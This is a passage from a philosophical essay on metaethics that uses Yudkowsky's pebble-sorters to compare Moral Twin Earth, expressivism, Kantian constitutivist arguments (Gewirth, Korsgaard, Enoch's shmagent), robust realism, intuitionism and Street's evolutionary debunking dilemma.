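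A person may also lack the single standard that Yudkowsky's theory needs. Suppose the values a person ended up with depended on the order in which they heard the same arguments. A critic pointed out that "right" might then name nothing, although people would presumably go on using the word and meaning something by it. Yudkowsky had already admitted, in the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, that moral change might not lead even one person to a single system of values. He could say that "right" names the values that all the possible results share. This would preserve the judgment that torturing babies is wrong, since that judgment probably survives any order of argument, but questions such as whether euthanasia is wrong might have no answer.

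### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's first objection resembles a thought experiment that the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced in the early 1990s. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers think that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, so someone from Earth who says "Water is H₂O" and an inhabitant who says "Water is not H₂O" do not contradict each other.

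The inhabitants of *Moral Twin Earth* use "right" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but their use of the word responds to different features of acts. Suppose our judgments depend on how much good an act does, and theirs depend on whether it complies with certain duties. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise in order to save five strangers, and a Twin says it is not. Horgan and Timmons expect us to say that these two really disagree. If so, "right" does not work like "water", and what the speakers share must be the word's role in guiding action.

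Horgan and Timmons argued against moral realists who thought that "right" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word as they do. Their argument is also a problem for Yudkowsky. "Correct" guides the pebble-sorters' choices much as "right" guides ours, so if a similar role is enough to make the two words translations of each other, the pebble-sorters are contradicting us. Yudkowsky can answer that it is not enough. In 2012 he argued that a machine devoted to paperclips would not share our feeling that an act is justified. It would have some other state, with a different content, that moved it towards paperclips.

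Two more recent replies are also open to him. In 2016 Janice Dowell argued that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are poor evidence about meaning, because speaking English well gives us no special insight into the words of an imaginary language. And in 2013 David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued that people can disagree even if they mean different things by the same word. Two sports fans arguing over whether a racehorse can be an athlete may know all the same facts about the horse but disagree about how to use the word "athlete", and the dispute can matter if a prize depends on it. Perhaps humans and pebble-sorters could have a similar dispute about which standard to use for running a shared planet. This would explain why they seem to disagree even though their two words have different meanings.

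If humans and pebble-sorters are arguing over which standard to use, could anything make one standard the better choice? The Swedish philosopher Matti Eklund pressed this question in 2017. He considers communities with *alternative normative concepts*, which guide action as "ought" and "right" do but apply to different acts. If we asked which concepts one ought to use, we would be using our "ought", and they would use theirs, so each community may find that it ought to keep its own concepts. That won't satisfy someone who thinks that reality itself favours certain ways of acting, but it is hard even to phrase the question neutrally.

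Eklund explores one way to get such an answer, the idea that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. If "right" and "correct" played exactly the same role, they would refer to the same property, and humans and pebble-sorters could not both be right about it. The two sides would then disagree after all, but this would not show which was mistaken.

Yudkowsky would probably reject Eklund's question. In 2012 he argued that anyone who worries that doing right is not "really" better than making paperclips must mean something by "really better". If they spell it out, they will have another way of ranking options, and the same worry will apply to it. This is a strong challenge to people who think there is a neutral question, because they have to say what it is. But it doesn't remove the need to choose, since a person who knew exactly which acts are h-right and which are p-right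 could still wonder which ones to do. Yudkowsky would say that this person is asking what is h-right again, and his critics deny it.

### Disagreeing about what to do

*Expressivists* take the critics' side on this point. They hold that calling an act right is fundamentally a way of expressing an attitude or a plan, not of describing the act. On this view, the human and the pebble-sorter disagree about what to do, as two people do when one wants to open a window and the other wants to keep it shut. Neither needs to have a false belief. The best-known recent defenders are the British philosopher Simon Blackburn and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard.

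A standard objection, due to Peter Geach, concerns sentences such as "If killing is wrong, then hiring a killer is wrong." People can accept this sentence without disapproving of anything, so "wrong" does not seem to express disapproval in it. Gibbard answers by representing a judgment as a set of pairs (*w*, *h*), where *w* is a complete way the world might be and *h* is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. The factual judgment "the switch stops the train" rules out pairs because of their *w*, while "the thing to do is to flip the switch" rules out pairs because of their *h*. The sentence about hired killers rules out only pairs whose plan forbids killing but allows hiring someone to do it. Critics such as Mark Schroeder object that Gibbard assumes plans can contradict one another as beliefs can, and that an expressivist ought to explain why they can.

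The pairs show exactly how this differs from Yudkowsky's view. Suppose a human judges that the thing to do is leave a heap unfinished and save the child, while a pebble-sorter judges that the thing to do in the same situation is finish the heap. No pair is compatible with both judgments, so the two disagree. But if the human says only that saving the child is h-right and the pebble-sorter says only that finishing the heap is p-right, many pairs are compatible with both claims.

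Whether they disagree therefore depends on what each plans to do if in the other's situation. A tolerant human might think that if she were a pebble-sorter and no one was in danger, she should sort pebbles, and then they would have nothing to argue about. They do disagree when the child is in danger, because few humans would excuse someone from saving the child on the grounds that he cared only about heaps.

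Expressivists can also explain the case of the pill. Blackburn, who calls his programme *quasi-realism*, wants to show that people who only express attitudes can still say everything that realists say. On his view, someone who says "Killing would be wrong even if I came to approve of it" is expressing their present disapproval of the killing in that imagined future, and of the person they would have become. So expressivists can reach Yudkowsky's verdict on the pill and still say that we disagree with the pebble-sorters.

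They have more trouble with error. Blackburn suggests that when people admit they could be wrong about something moral, they mean that some improvement, such as more information or sympathy, would change their view. In 2007 Andy Egan objected that some of a person's views might survive every change the person would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, that person could not think these views might be mistaken, but could think so of anyone else's. This is very close to Chappell's second objection to Yudkowsky, because both theories measure a person's mistakes against standards the person already accepts.

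Expressivism is a minority view. *Beyond Normativity* (Finlay 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which only 15 per cent of specialists favoured it as an account of morality. Finlay thinks the debate keeps repeating itself because words such as "ought", "reason" and "matters" are ambiguous in four ways. Most writers distinguish only two uses, which he considers too simple: a *mundane* use, on which keeping one's queen matters for winning at chess, and a *special* use, on which something really matters. Philosophers pick a word that seems to have only the special use, somebody points out a mundane use, and they move on to another word. If he is right, people were bound to ask whether "h-right" acts are *really* right, and a new word would not have prevented the question.

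Finlay traces the ambiguity to two features of thoughts about what one ought to do. Their content describes something, and the thinker has them from a perspective with its own motives. He argues that each of the main theories goes wrong by treating these two features as one. The distinction fits the pebble-sorters well. The contents of "saving the child is right" and "finishing the heap is correct" are compatible, as Yudkowsky maintains, but the motives behind them conflict, as the expressivists maintain. When the train is coming, a human and a pebble-sorter at the same switch could agree on every description of what is happening and still fight over the switch.

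## Arguments that every rational agent would have to accept

A human and a pebble-sorter fighting over a railway switch may agree about every fact. To end the fight by argument, the human would need premises that the pebble-sorter cannot reject and that lead to saving the child. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant have looked for such premises in what it takes to act at all, so that their arguments would apply to any rational agent, whatever it valued. Yudkowsky denies that any argument could convince every possible mind, and he describes how to build, for any given argument, a mind that resists it.

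### The little grey man

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky treats a mind as a physical system in which agreeing with an argument is a physical event. Suppose a machine accepts an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor. A little grey man climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so this machine rejects the argument. For the argument to convince every possible mind, something would have to stop the grey man, and the machine contains no mechanism for doing so.

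Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth chances to be false. But some claims hold for every member of a collection, however large. For example, each of these minds can be specified in a trillion bits or less. The grey man is more convincing because he supplies a counterexample to any argument someone proposes.

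Yudkowsky thinks people find this disturbing because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that could review the mind's program and overrule it. He thinks there is no such core, because the program is the mind. He accepts that some arguments might convince every human with an intact brain, but that would be a fact about human brains.

### What the Tortoise lacks

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Lewis Carroll's Tortoise agrees with almost everything Achilles says, but no number of extra premises could bring him to the conclusion. His agreement makes him harder to dismiss than a machine with a trapdoor. Their argument, taken from Euclid, is that two sides of a triangle are each equal to the same length, so they are equal to each other. When Achilles says that Logic would force the Tortoise to agree, the Tortoise has him write that down as another premise. Months later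 they have reached step 1,001, with several million to go.

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky explains what the Tortoise is missing. A mind needs *dynamics*, things it does, as well as statements it stores. He applies this to action using an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind may believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle, but it will do nothing unless it also has a process that turns "this is fuzzle" into movement. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things won't help. A proof that minds with such a process are more fuzzle won't help either, unless the mind already rewrites itself to become more fuzzle.

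A pebble-sorter could therefore accept that saving the child is right in our sense and still stay beside her heap, because only judgments about heaps move her to act. One commenter on the essay objected that having to start somewhere doesn't show that one has started in the right place. This is true of humans as much as of pebble-sorters.

### Persuading a mind and committing an agent

The Tortoise is mistaken not to accept Euclid's conclusion, because the premises he has granted guarantee it. This is true whether or not anyone can make him see it, and his refusal is no reason to doubt Euclid's argument. "Compelling" can therefore mean two things. An argument *persuades* every mind if every mind that considered it would end up accepting it. An argument *commits* every agent if nobody could reject its conclusion without going against something they accept simply by being an agent.

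The grey man shows that no argument persuades every mind, as would any mind that rejected everything it heard. Kantians never claimed otherwise. Kant's *categorical imperative* requires people to act only on principles that they could will as a law for everyone. He knew that people break it, but claimed that it binds them even when they do. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address that claim, which still needs a defence.

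If failing to persuade every possible mind were enough to discredit a subject, it would discredit mathematics and science too. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) makes this point with several examples of unteachable minds, one of them borrowed from Yudkowsky. Suppose someone is certain that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, each with an independent 1/4 chance of being red. After drawing three red balls, they should still give the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, because on their assumption the earlier balls carry no information about the others. This person calculates correctly but never learns anything from the urn. A possible mind could be just as immovable about the age of the earth, but that would not change how old the earth is.

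A commenter replied that people who worry about morality are thinking of a narrower group of minds. Any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would eventually accept something close to modern physics, but a sane and intelligent paperclip-maker need not come to value life or justice. Another commenter suspected that "sane" here just means "reasons as we do". A third answered that a sane mind is one that tends to reach true conclusions from many different kinds of evidence. This seems a good definition because it doesn't mention any particular rule of reasoning. Sanity about values is hard to define in the same way. If a sane mind is one that tends to value what is valuable, humans and pebble-sorters will disagree about which minds qualify.

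The comparison with mathematics removes a bad objection to morality, but it doesn't show that a pebble-sorter is committed to anything about children. The Tortoise at least granted Euclid's premises, while the pebble-sorter hasn't granted any moral ones. A *constitutive argument* tries to supply the missing premises by showing that anyone who acts has already accepted some value or norm, because accepting it is part of being an agent.

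### Gewirth: from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave one of the best-known arguments of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step says what an agent must accept from their own point of view:

1. I do X for purpose E.
2. I regard E as good, at least to the extent that I act for it.
3. I need freedom and well-being (such as life and health) to act for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
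4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

If this argument works, a thoroughly selfish man contradicts himself whenever he acts and denies that other people have rights. Critics mostly dispute step 4. Gewirth defends it by arguing that if the man refused to claim a right, he would have to accept that other people may take away his freedom and well-being, which he has just said he must have.

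The two statements don't seem to conflict, because "I must have them" is about what his purposes require, while "other people may take them" is about what others are permitted to do. If two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will support only one of them, each needs it and will fight for it, but neither has to think the other does wrong by fighting back.

Gewirth could weaken step 4, so that the man claims only that, given his own purposes, other people had better leave him alone. Step 6 would then require him to accept only that every other agent can make the same claim given *their* purposes, which is what each sailor already thinks about the other. To be consistent, he must admit that their needs are reasons for them, but he need not treat those needs as reasons for himself.

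### Korsgaard: from reasons to humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts this criticism of arguments from consistency and tries another route in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. People answer by relying on a *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion. A psychiatrist who feels tempted to gossip about a patient may reject the idea because a psychiatrist doesn't do that. The argument runs roughly as follows:

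1. A reflective agent cannot act until she treats something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on a practical identity.
3. She could give up most of her particular identities, but she must keep some identity or she would have no reasons at all.
4. She needs one because she is a reflective creature who acts on reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by her *humanity*. Her humanity is therefore the source of her reasons, and she must value it if she is to value anything.
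5. Reasons are not private, so she must value the humanity of other people too.

Korsgaard concedes that the early steps do not lead to morality, since an agent might see herself only as the guardian of her own interests. G. A. Cohen, replying to her in the same book, imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it to do something hideous. Korsgaard's answer, which depends on step 4, was that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, but that if he kept reflecting he would discover a deeper obligation to give up the role.

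Step 4 moves from needing a reflective nature to valuing it. People need eyes to admire a painting, but they needn't think that their eyes make it beautiful. Likewise, people need a reflective nature to have reasons, but that doesn't show that this nature gives the reasons their force. Korsgaard fills the gap with an idea from Kant, that things matter because they matter to us, so we must take ourselves to matter. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she restates it as the claim that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. Robust moral realists will reject this idea because they think that some things matter whatever anyone cares about. Others object that whatever gives things value need not be valuable itself.

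Philosophers are still trying to repair this step. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) rebuilds the argument in response to three critics, Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton. On its reading, Korsgaard holds that we all value a practical identity as potential citizens of a "kingdom of ends" (Kant's name for a community of all rational beings), rather than freedom in itself. This makes the conclusion more clearly moral, but harder to defend as one that everyone who acts must accept.

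Korsgaard bases step 5 on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible to share, because nothing would distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. She thinks reasons must be shareable too. If you call out a woman's name in the street, she can walk on only by ignoring you. If a man is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it, he will realise that he would resent it and would think his tormentor obliged to stop. Korsgaard argues that by understanding the question, he has admitted that you are both *someone*, and that whatever obliges others to treat him a certain way also obliges him to treat you that way.

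This describes well how most people respond to one another. But Wittgenstein's argument, if it succeeds, shows that it must be possible to communicate reasons, and a person can understand someone else's reason without taking it as her own. A good chess player understands why her opponent wants to protect his king, and she uses that knowledge to attack it.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch raised an objection in 2006 that would apply to both arguments even if every step were valid. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and the rules do not supply that reason. Suppose some aim is built into agency, as trying to checkmate is built into chess. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without that aim. When told that it isn't really acting, it answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A defender could show that the shmagent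 is missing something only by giving it a reason to be an agent, and the nature of agency cannot provide one.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that someone can leave the chessboard to consider whether chess is worth playing, but considering whether to be an agent is itself something that agents do. The philosopher David Velleman had similarly argued that even a person deciding whether to commit suicide weighs reasons and chooses means, and so acts as an agent until the end. If the shmagent really asks for a reason, it is therefore already an agent. If it only produces the sounds, Ferrero says, it is no more of a threat than a parrot taught to recite them.

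Enoch answers that a person who cannot leave the game could still play it half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as their own. Ferrero objects that this comparison fails too. Merely going through the motions of chess isn't playing chess, but pretending to act is itself an action.

This seems right about pretending, but it doesn't fully answer Enoch's worry. A person who is fully an agent can still wonder whether the standards of agency deserve their allegiance. Telling them they used those standards to ask the question doesn't answer it, just as having to rely on reasoning to examine reasoning is not evidence that reasoning works. Ferrero concedes that agency might fail by its own standards on reflection, and that his reply disarms the shmagent without refuting it. Enoch never thought the challenge needed a real opponent. In his view, sceptical arguments reveal conflicts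 among our own commitments, and silencing the sceptic does not resolve them. He developed the comparison with scepticism about knowledge in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010).

Hille Paakkunainen's 2018 paper *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that there may be no reason to be an agent, but that the nature of agency could still give agents reasons to act. Similarly, a man can have duties to his daughter even if he had no reason to become a father. This is a better reply than inescapability because it does not require proof that the shmagent is impossible. But it defends only the general strategy, and someone still has to show which reasons agency provides.

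### What a pebble-sorter would have to accept

A pebble-sorter carrying two pebbles to a heap of five is an agent on any of these accounts. She acts for a purpose and can explain it, and if she felt an urge to add an eighth pebble, she could step back and reject it.

Ferrero describes agency very generally, as the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons and to ask for and give such reasons. He doesn't try to derive any particular values from it. Standards this general would count against a pebble-sorter who wanted correct heaps but kept building heaps of 91 after seeing that 91 pebbles form 7 rows of 13. They give no reason to object to heap-sorting itself. Velleman holds that people who act aim to make sense to themselves, and he thinks this favours morality without requiring it. A pebble-sorter who spends her life on heaps fully meets this aim. The *Humean constructivists*, who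 hold that an agent's reasons come from what that agent already values, would expect this result.

Gewirth's argument seems more promising. The pebble-sorter needs freedom and well-being to carry her pebbles, so step 3 seems to apply to her. But she wants the heap to reach 7 pebbles and does not mind who completes it. If her neighbours could build more correct heaps by locking her up, her values would give her no reason to complain, so she need not claim a right against them. Gewirth could reply that without freedom she couldn't act for any purpose, including building heaps. That is true, but her own activity matters to her only when it produces correct heaps.

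Suppose she had to accept the whole argument anyway. It would then be wrong for her to pull down our houses for stones, and wrong for us to scatter her heaps if doing so would harm her well-being. She might even have a duty to help the child, if it counts as an agent or will become one. These would be real duties, and they would not come from her interest in heaps. She could still think that only correct heaps are worth making, because a right to freedom limits how she may pursue her purposes without determining what those purposes are.

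Korsgaard's argument would change her more deeply if she accepted step 4. But she thinks a heap of 7 matters because 7 is prime, and it has never occurred to her that heaps matter because pebble-sorters care about them. Many humans similarly think a child's pain would be bad even if nobody cared about it. She can therefore reject the Kantian idea behind step 4 and go on sorting, with plenty of reasons to act.

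If the pebble-sorter accepted both step 4 and step 5, she would have to value reflective creatures, including humans, for their own sake. She could no longer hold that only heaps matter, and one of our values, respect for persons, would have support that did not depend on our already holding it. For the same reason, we would have to value her and give her purposes some weight because they are hers, which might mean we owed her some help with her heaps. Korsgaard expects that intelligent aliens would share our concepts of the right and the good, which she takes to name the problems of what to do and what to care about, but she allows that they might solve those problems differently. A human and a pebble-sorter who agreed with Korsgaard would both save the child before finishing the heap, but her argument would not settle whether playing the piano afterwards was a better use of their time than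 sorting pebbles.

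## Moral facts independent of any framework, and how we could know them

Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to find moral requirements within agency. Other philosophers reject that approach. They think it is a fact that a child's suffering is bad, whatever any agent values, just as it is a fact that 91 is 7 × 13. If there are such facts, a whole framework of values can be mistaken even if it meets all its own standards.

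### What robust realists claim

*Robust moral realism* is the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone values or would value. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, does not count someone as a realist if they think an act is wrong when we would condemn it after enough reflection. Such a person can say that people are often mistaken about what is wrong, but still thinks moral truth depends on our attitudes taken as a whole.

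Moral realists can allow that people's attitudes are among the facts that determine whether a moral claim is true. If Hitler had valued peace and human rights, he would not have been morally depraved. Given what he did value, realists think he was depraved whatever anyone thinks of him.

On Yudkowsky's view, our actual values fix what "right" refers to, although the view can sound realist. Street calls fixing the reference this way "rigidifying" and does not count it as realism, because another community could do the same with its own word, and nothing independent of both communities would make either word the better one. Robust realists think that something independent of both communities does make one of the words better.

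Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists identify them with ordinary facts, perhaps about what helps people flourish. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote 2022) discusses the best-known version, "Cornell realism", which Horgan and Timmons attacked with their Moral Twin Earth argument. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not natural facts. Max Khan Hayward lists Parfit, T. M. Scanlon, Thomas Nagel and David Enoch among the supporters of non-naturalism.

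Realism is attractive partly because it fits the way people argue. Brogaard and Slote point out that people debate fiercely whether it is wrong to add alluring flavours to e-cigarettes, but don't debate "I don't like broccoli" that way. The pebble-sorters, however, argue about heaps at least as fiercely, and realism does not in itself favour humans. If there are independent facts about what matters, one of them could be that only heaps matter. Under realism, the two species can be right or wrong, but it remains open which of them is right and how anyone could tell.

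### The light in the sky

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If the gods have a good reason for loving it, people could appeal to that reason without mentioning the gods. If the gods have no reason, cruelty would have been pious if they had loved it, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about piety.

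Yudkowsky raises a similar problem for anyone who hopes to find a source of morality outside humanity. In *The Meaning of Right* he imagines a great light in the sky that declares pain better than happiness and tells people to kill babies. He replies that "it would still be your own decision to follow it". If physicists found tiny labels on electrons stating what was valuable, people could likewise ask why they should take any notice. When he was younger, he tried to be ready to obey such a light because he thought it was his duty, so even his obedience would have depended on a value he already held.

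The example combines two objections to realism. The first is that a command cannot make something right just by being a command. Non-naturalists agree, because they don't think moral facts are commands. They would say that a light in the sky was worth following only if it indicated moral facts correctly, as a good thermometer indicates the temperature.

The second objection is that people have to use their own judgment to decide whether to believe the light. This is true, but it doesn't make moral truths depend on anyone's judgment. If two thermometers disagree, a doctor has to judge which one to trust, but the patient's temperature is the same whichever she chooses.

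However, the doctor can test her thermometers in melting ice, and nobody has a comparable test for the light. Most people who heard the order to kill babies would decide that the light was unreliable because they believe that killing babies is wrong. Pebble-sorters would likewise dismiss a light that praised heaps of 8. So even if moral facts are independent of us, people need some moral judgments they can trust before checking them, and realists have to explain how there could be any.

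### Trusting what seems true

*Intuitionists*, such as Moore, hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Critics have often accused them of believing in a mysterious moral sense. The American philosophers Robert Audi and Michael Huemer have recently defended intuitionism without appealing to such a sense.

Audi relies on self-evidence. A truth is *self-evident*, in his sense, if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. It need not be obvious, and people may reject it because they haven't yet understood it properly. For example, someone may have to think for a long time about what a promise is before seeing that there is always some reason to keep one. People can also argue for a self-evident truth, and they can change their minds about whether something is self-evident. Nobody has to protect Audi's stopping points from criticism,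 so they are not dogmas in Albert's sense.

Huemer argues in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that if something seems true to a person, that gives them some justification for believing it, unless they have grounds for doubt. He applies this principle to perception and memory as well as to morality. He also argues that critics of the principle rely on it, because they reject it on the basis of what seems true to them.

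Either account would answer Sextus, who said that an unsupported assumption is no more credible than its opposite. For most people, "suffering is bad" seems true when they understand it and "suffering is good" doesn't, so they have some reason to prefer the first.

It would seem obvious to a pebble-sorter intuitionist that nothing matters except correct heaps. By Huemer's principle, she starts with as much justification as we do. Huemer can accept this, since people can be justified in believing something false. On Audi's account the two sides are not equal, because only truths can be self-evident and at most one side is right. But the pebble-sorter will say that humans have not adequately understood what a heap of 7 is. Both sides feel that they understand the matter well, so neither can use that feeling to determine who is right.

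Meeting the other species might itself give humans and pebble-sorters grounds for doubt. If two witnesses with no known faults contradict each other, a judge who has no other evidence should not simply believe one of them. An intuitionist can reply that we have other evidence, because we can see for ourselves that suffering matters. That may be reasonable for a human to think, but a pebble-sorter would also say it can see for itself that heaps matter.

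### Scanlon's domains

Scanlon thinks it is a mistake to look for outside support. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), he divides claims into domains, such as mathematics, natural science, and claims about reasons for action. The standards of a domain settle which of its claims are true, provided these don't conflict with claims in other domains. For example, we can use arithmetic to work out whether there is a prime number between 90 and 96 without first locating numbers in space. Claims about witches fail because they conflict with what science has shown about causes and effects. The claim that a child's pain is a reason to help has no such conflict, so we can settle it by thinking carefully about reasons.

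This is a good reply to anyone who rejects moral facts because no scientific instrument could detect them. But the pebble-sorters also have a domain, with an exact standard and no conflict with science. If they claim only that heaps of 7 are correct and heaps of 8 are not, Scanlon can agree with them.

Suppose the pebble-sorters claim instead that everyone has most reason to build heaps. This is a claim about reasons, so it falls in the same domain as our claim about the child, and Scanlon can call it false. But he would reach that verdict by thinking about reasons in the way that seems right to us, and pebble-sorters who relied on what seemed right to them would reach the opposite one. Scanlon could say that they were thinking badly, but he would have to show this from within the domain. His view defends our right to carry on with moral argument, but it does not provide the external justification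 that many people hoped for from realism.

### Street's dilemma

Intuitionists say that people may trust a moral appearance unless they have grounds for doubt. Street argues that if realism is true, evolution provides such grounds. Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. People in many cultures do tend to have the values one would expect from selection. They think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that people who deliberately harm others deserve to be shunned. Chimpanzees seem to feel something similar toward those that have groomed them or shared food.

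On her account, people inherited not moral principles but more basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. People can reflect on these tendencies and reject them, but if the tendencies had been very different, their moral judgments would have been different too. A male lion may kill cubs that are not his own, and their mother soon accepts him as a mate. If humans had evolved like lions, they might not find infanticide horrifying.

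A realist has to say how natural selection is related to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, Street says, our situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. People could have had so many different values that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed them towards the true ones. Most of our moral beliefs would therefore probably be mistaken, a conclusion she thinks is too sceptical to accept.

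The realist may answer that people have corrected their values by reflecting on them. Sharon Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But people who reflect on a value have to judge it by their other values, which natural selection also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

If there is a relation, Street argues that it would have to be *tracking*, meaning that our ancestors had more descendants because they could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Tracking is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a rival explains the evidence better. On her *adaptive link account*, moral judgments were useful because they connected situations with helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People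 who believed they should care for their children cared for them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not the belief was true.

She gives three reasons for preferring this account:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't mention moral truths.
- It is clearer. Anyone can see why it helps to notice a predator, but nobody has explained how it would help to notice a non-natural fact, which can't eat anyone.
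- It explains more. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think this tendency is mistaken, so its truth can't explain why we have it, but its past usefulness can.

Naturalists can explain tracking more easily, because natural facts have effects. If goodness were whatever keeps a community healthy, noticing it could well have given our ancestors an evolutionary advantage. Street replies that they would also have needed to be right that goodness was *that* natural property and not some other, and that selection would have favoured the useful opinion about this whether or not it was true. A few philosophers defend tracking directly. Marc Artiga argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the three main objections to it fail, but the more popular reply does not rely on tracking.

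### A third factor

Enoch accepts that realists have something to explain, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises the problem as he sees it. Realists think that our moral beliefs match the moral truths to some extent, but also that these truths do not depend on our beliefs and have no effects on anything. If neither influences the other, the match looks like a coincidence. It need not be one, since two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if one person set them both.

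*The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch 2010) proposes survival as a *third factor* that could connect moral beliefs with moral truths. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive. Since survival is at least somewhat good, selection favoured beliefs that led people towards something good, without having to detect goodness. People could then correct and extend their beliefs by reflection, since their starting points were not hopelessly wrong.

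Critics object that "survival is at least somewhat good" is itself a moral claim, and that natural selection would have led us to accept it even if it were false. Using it to show that moral beliefs are reliable seems to repeat Roxanne's mistake of checking her fuel gauge against itself.

Enoch's supporters can reply that every explanation of this kind has to start from some assumption. A biologist who explains why eyesight is reliable, for example, relies on what people have seen. Enoch's argument also has a more limited purpose than Roxanne's. He wants to show that people who already believe in moral truths are not committed to an incredible coincidence, and he does not claim to convince a sceptic. The moral premise seems legitimate for that purpose. Realism would be in serious trouble if even its supporters could not explain how they came to know any moral truths.

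Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, avoids assuming the premise that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad by considering what follows if it is true and if it is false. If it is true, selection has led us to many true beliefs, because it made us value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, we are badly mistaken about what matters, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion. Either way, Skarsaune argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already had. But this argument doesn't establish whether the premise is true.

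The pebble-sorters can make an argument parallel to Enoch's. If sexual selection produced their passion, then pebble-sorters who built prime heaps attracted more mates.

| | Human realist | Pebble-sorter realist |
|---|---|---|
| **Value premise** | Survival is at least somewhat good. | Prime heaps are at least somewhat good. |
| **Evolutionary premise** | Selection favoured beliefs that led people to survive. | Selection favoured beliefs that led pebble-sorters to build prime heaps. |
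| **Conclusion** | Selection favoured beliefs that led people towards something good. | Selection favoured beliefs that led pebble-sorters towards something good. |

The two arguments don't contradict each other, since survival and prime heaps could both be somewhat good. But premises this weak can't settle whether the child matters more than the heap, which is the question at the railway switch. A human could adopt the stronger premise that a child's life matters more than any heap, and a pebble-sorter could adopt the reverse, but each would then be assuming the answer to the question they disagree about.

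### What is left if we set every moral belief aside

Katia Vavova, in papers published in 2014 and 2015, argues that Street's sceptical step also needs moral premises. If we have to set aside *all* our moral beliefs, we have no idea what morality is like. For all we know, it requires us to survive, to build prime heaps, or to scream at anything purple. We then can't say that selection has probably led us away from the truth, just as a sailor who has no idea where Bermuda is can't say that the wind has blown her off course. If we may keep some of our moral beliefs, we can use them to assess selection's effects. Most people will then conclude that selection did fairly well in making them care for their children and badly in making them suspicious of outsiders.

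Street could reply that she doesn't need to know which values are true, because there are so many possible values that we would be very unlikely to hit on the true ones by luck. But this is a counting argument, like the ones about possible AI preferences, and its result depends on how probability is distributed among the possibilities. Someone who considers 1,000 moral codes equally likely gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, whereas someone who gives half the total probability to codes on which survival is good will think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that selection pushed us towards something good. Choosing between these distributions already requires some opinion about what is likely to matter.

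A more cautious critic would claim only that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are reliable. Vavova answers that we have no independent reason to think perception is reliable either, so if this were enough to undermine our moral beliefs, it would undermine nearly everything we believe.

The philosopher Richard Joyce gives an example that seems to support the critic. Suppose you learn that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. You should stop trusting this belief until you have checked it, even if you have no other evidence about who won. But the example works because you have kept most of your other beliefs. You know that such pills have nothing to do with who wins battles, and you know how to look up the result. Someone who has set aside every moral belief has no comparable knowledge about morality.

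Vavova's argument is convincing against the claim that evolution by itself shows that most of our moral beliefs are mistaken. But the pebble-sorters can use it just as well. If a human told them that their passion for heaps began as a courtship display, they could answer that once they set aside every belief about what matters, they have no reason to think that heaps don't matter. Both species can use the argument to answer evolutionary doubts, but neither can use it to show that the other is wrong.

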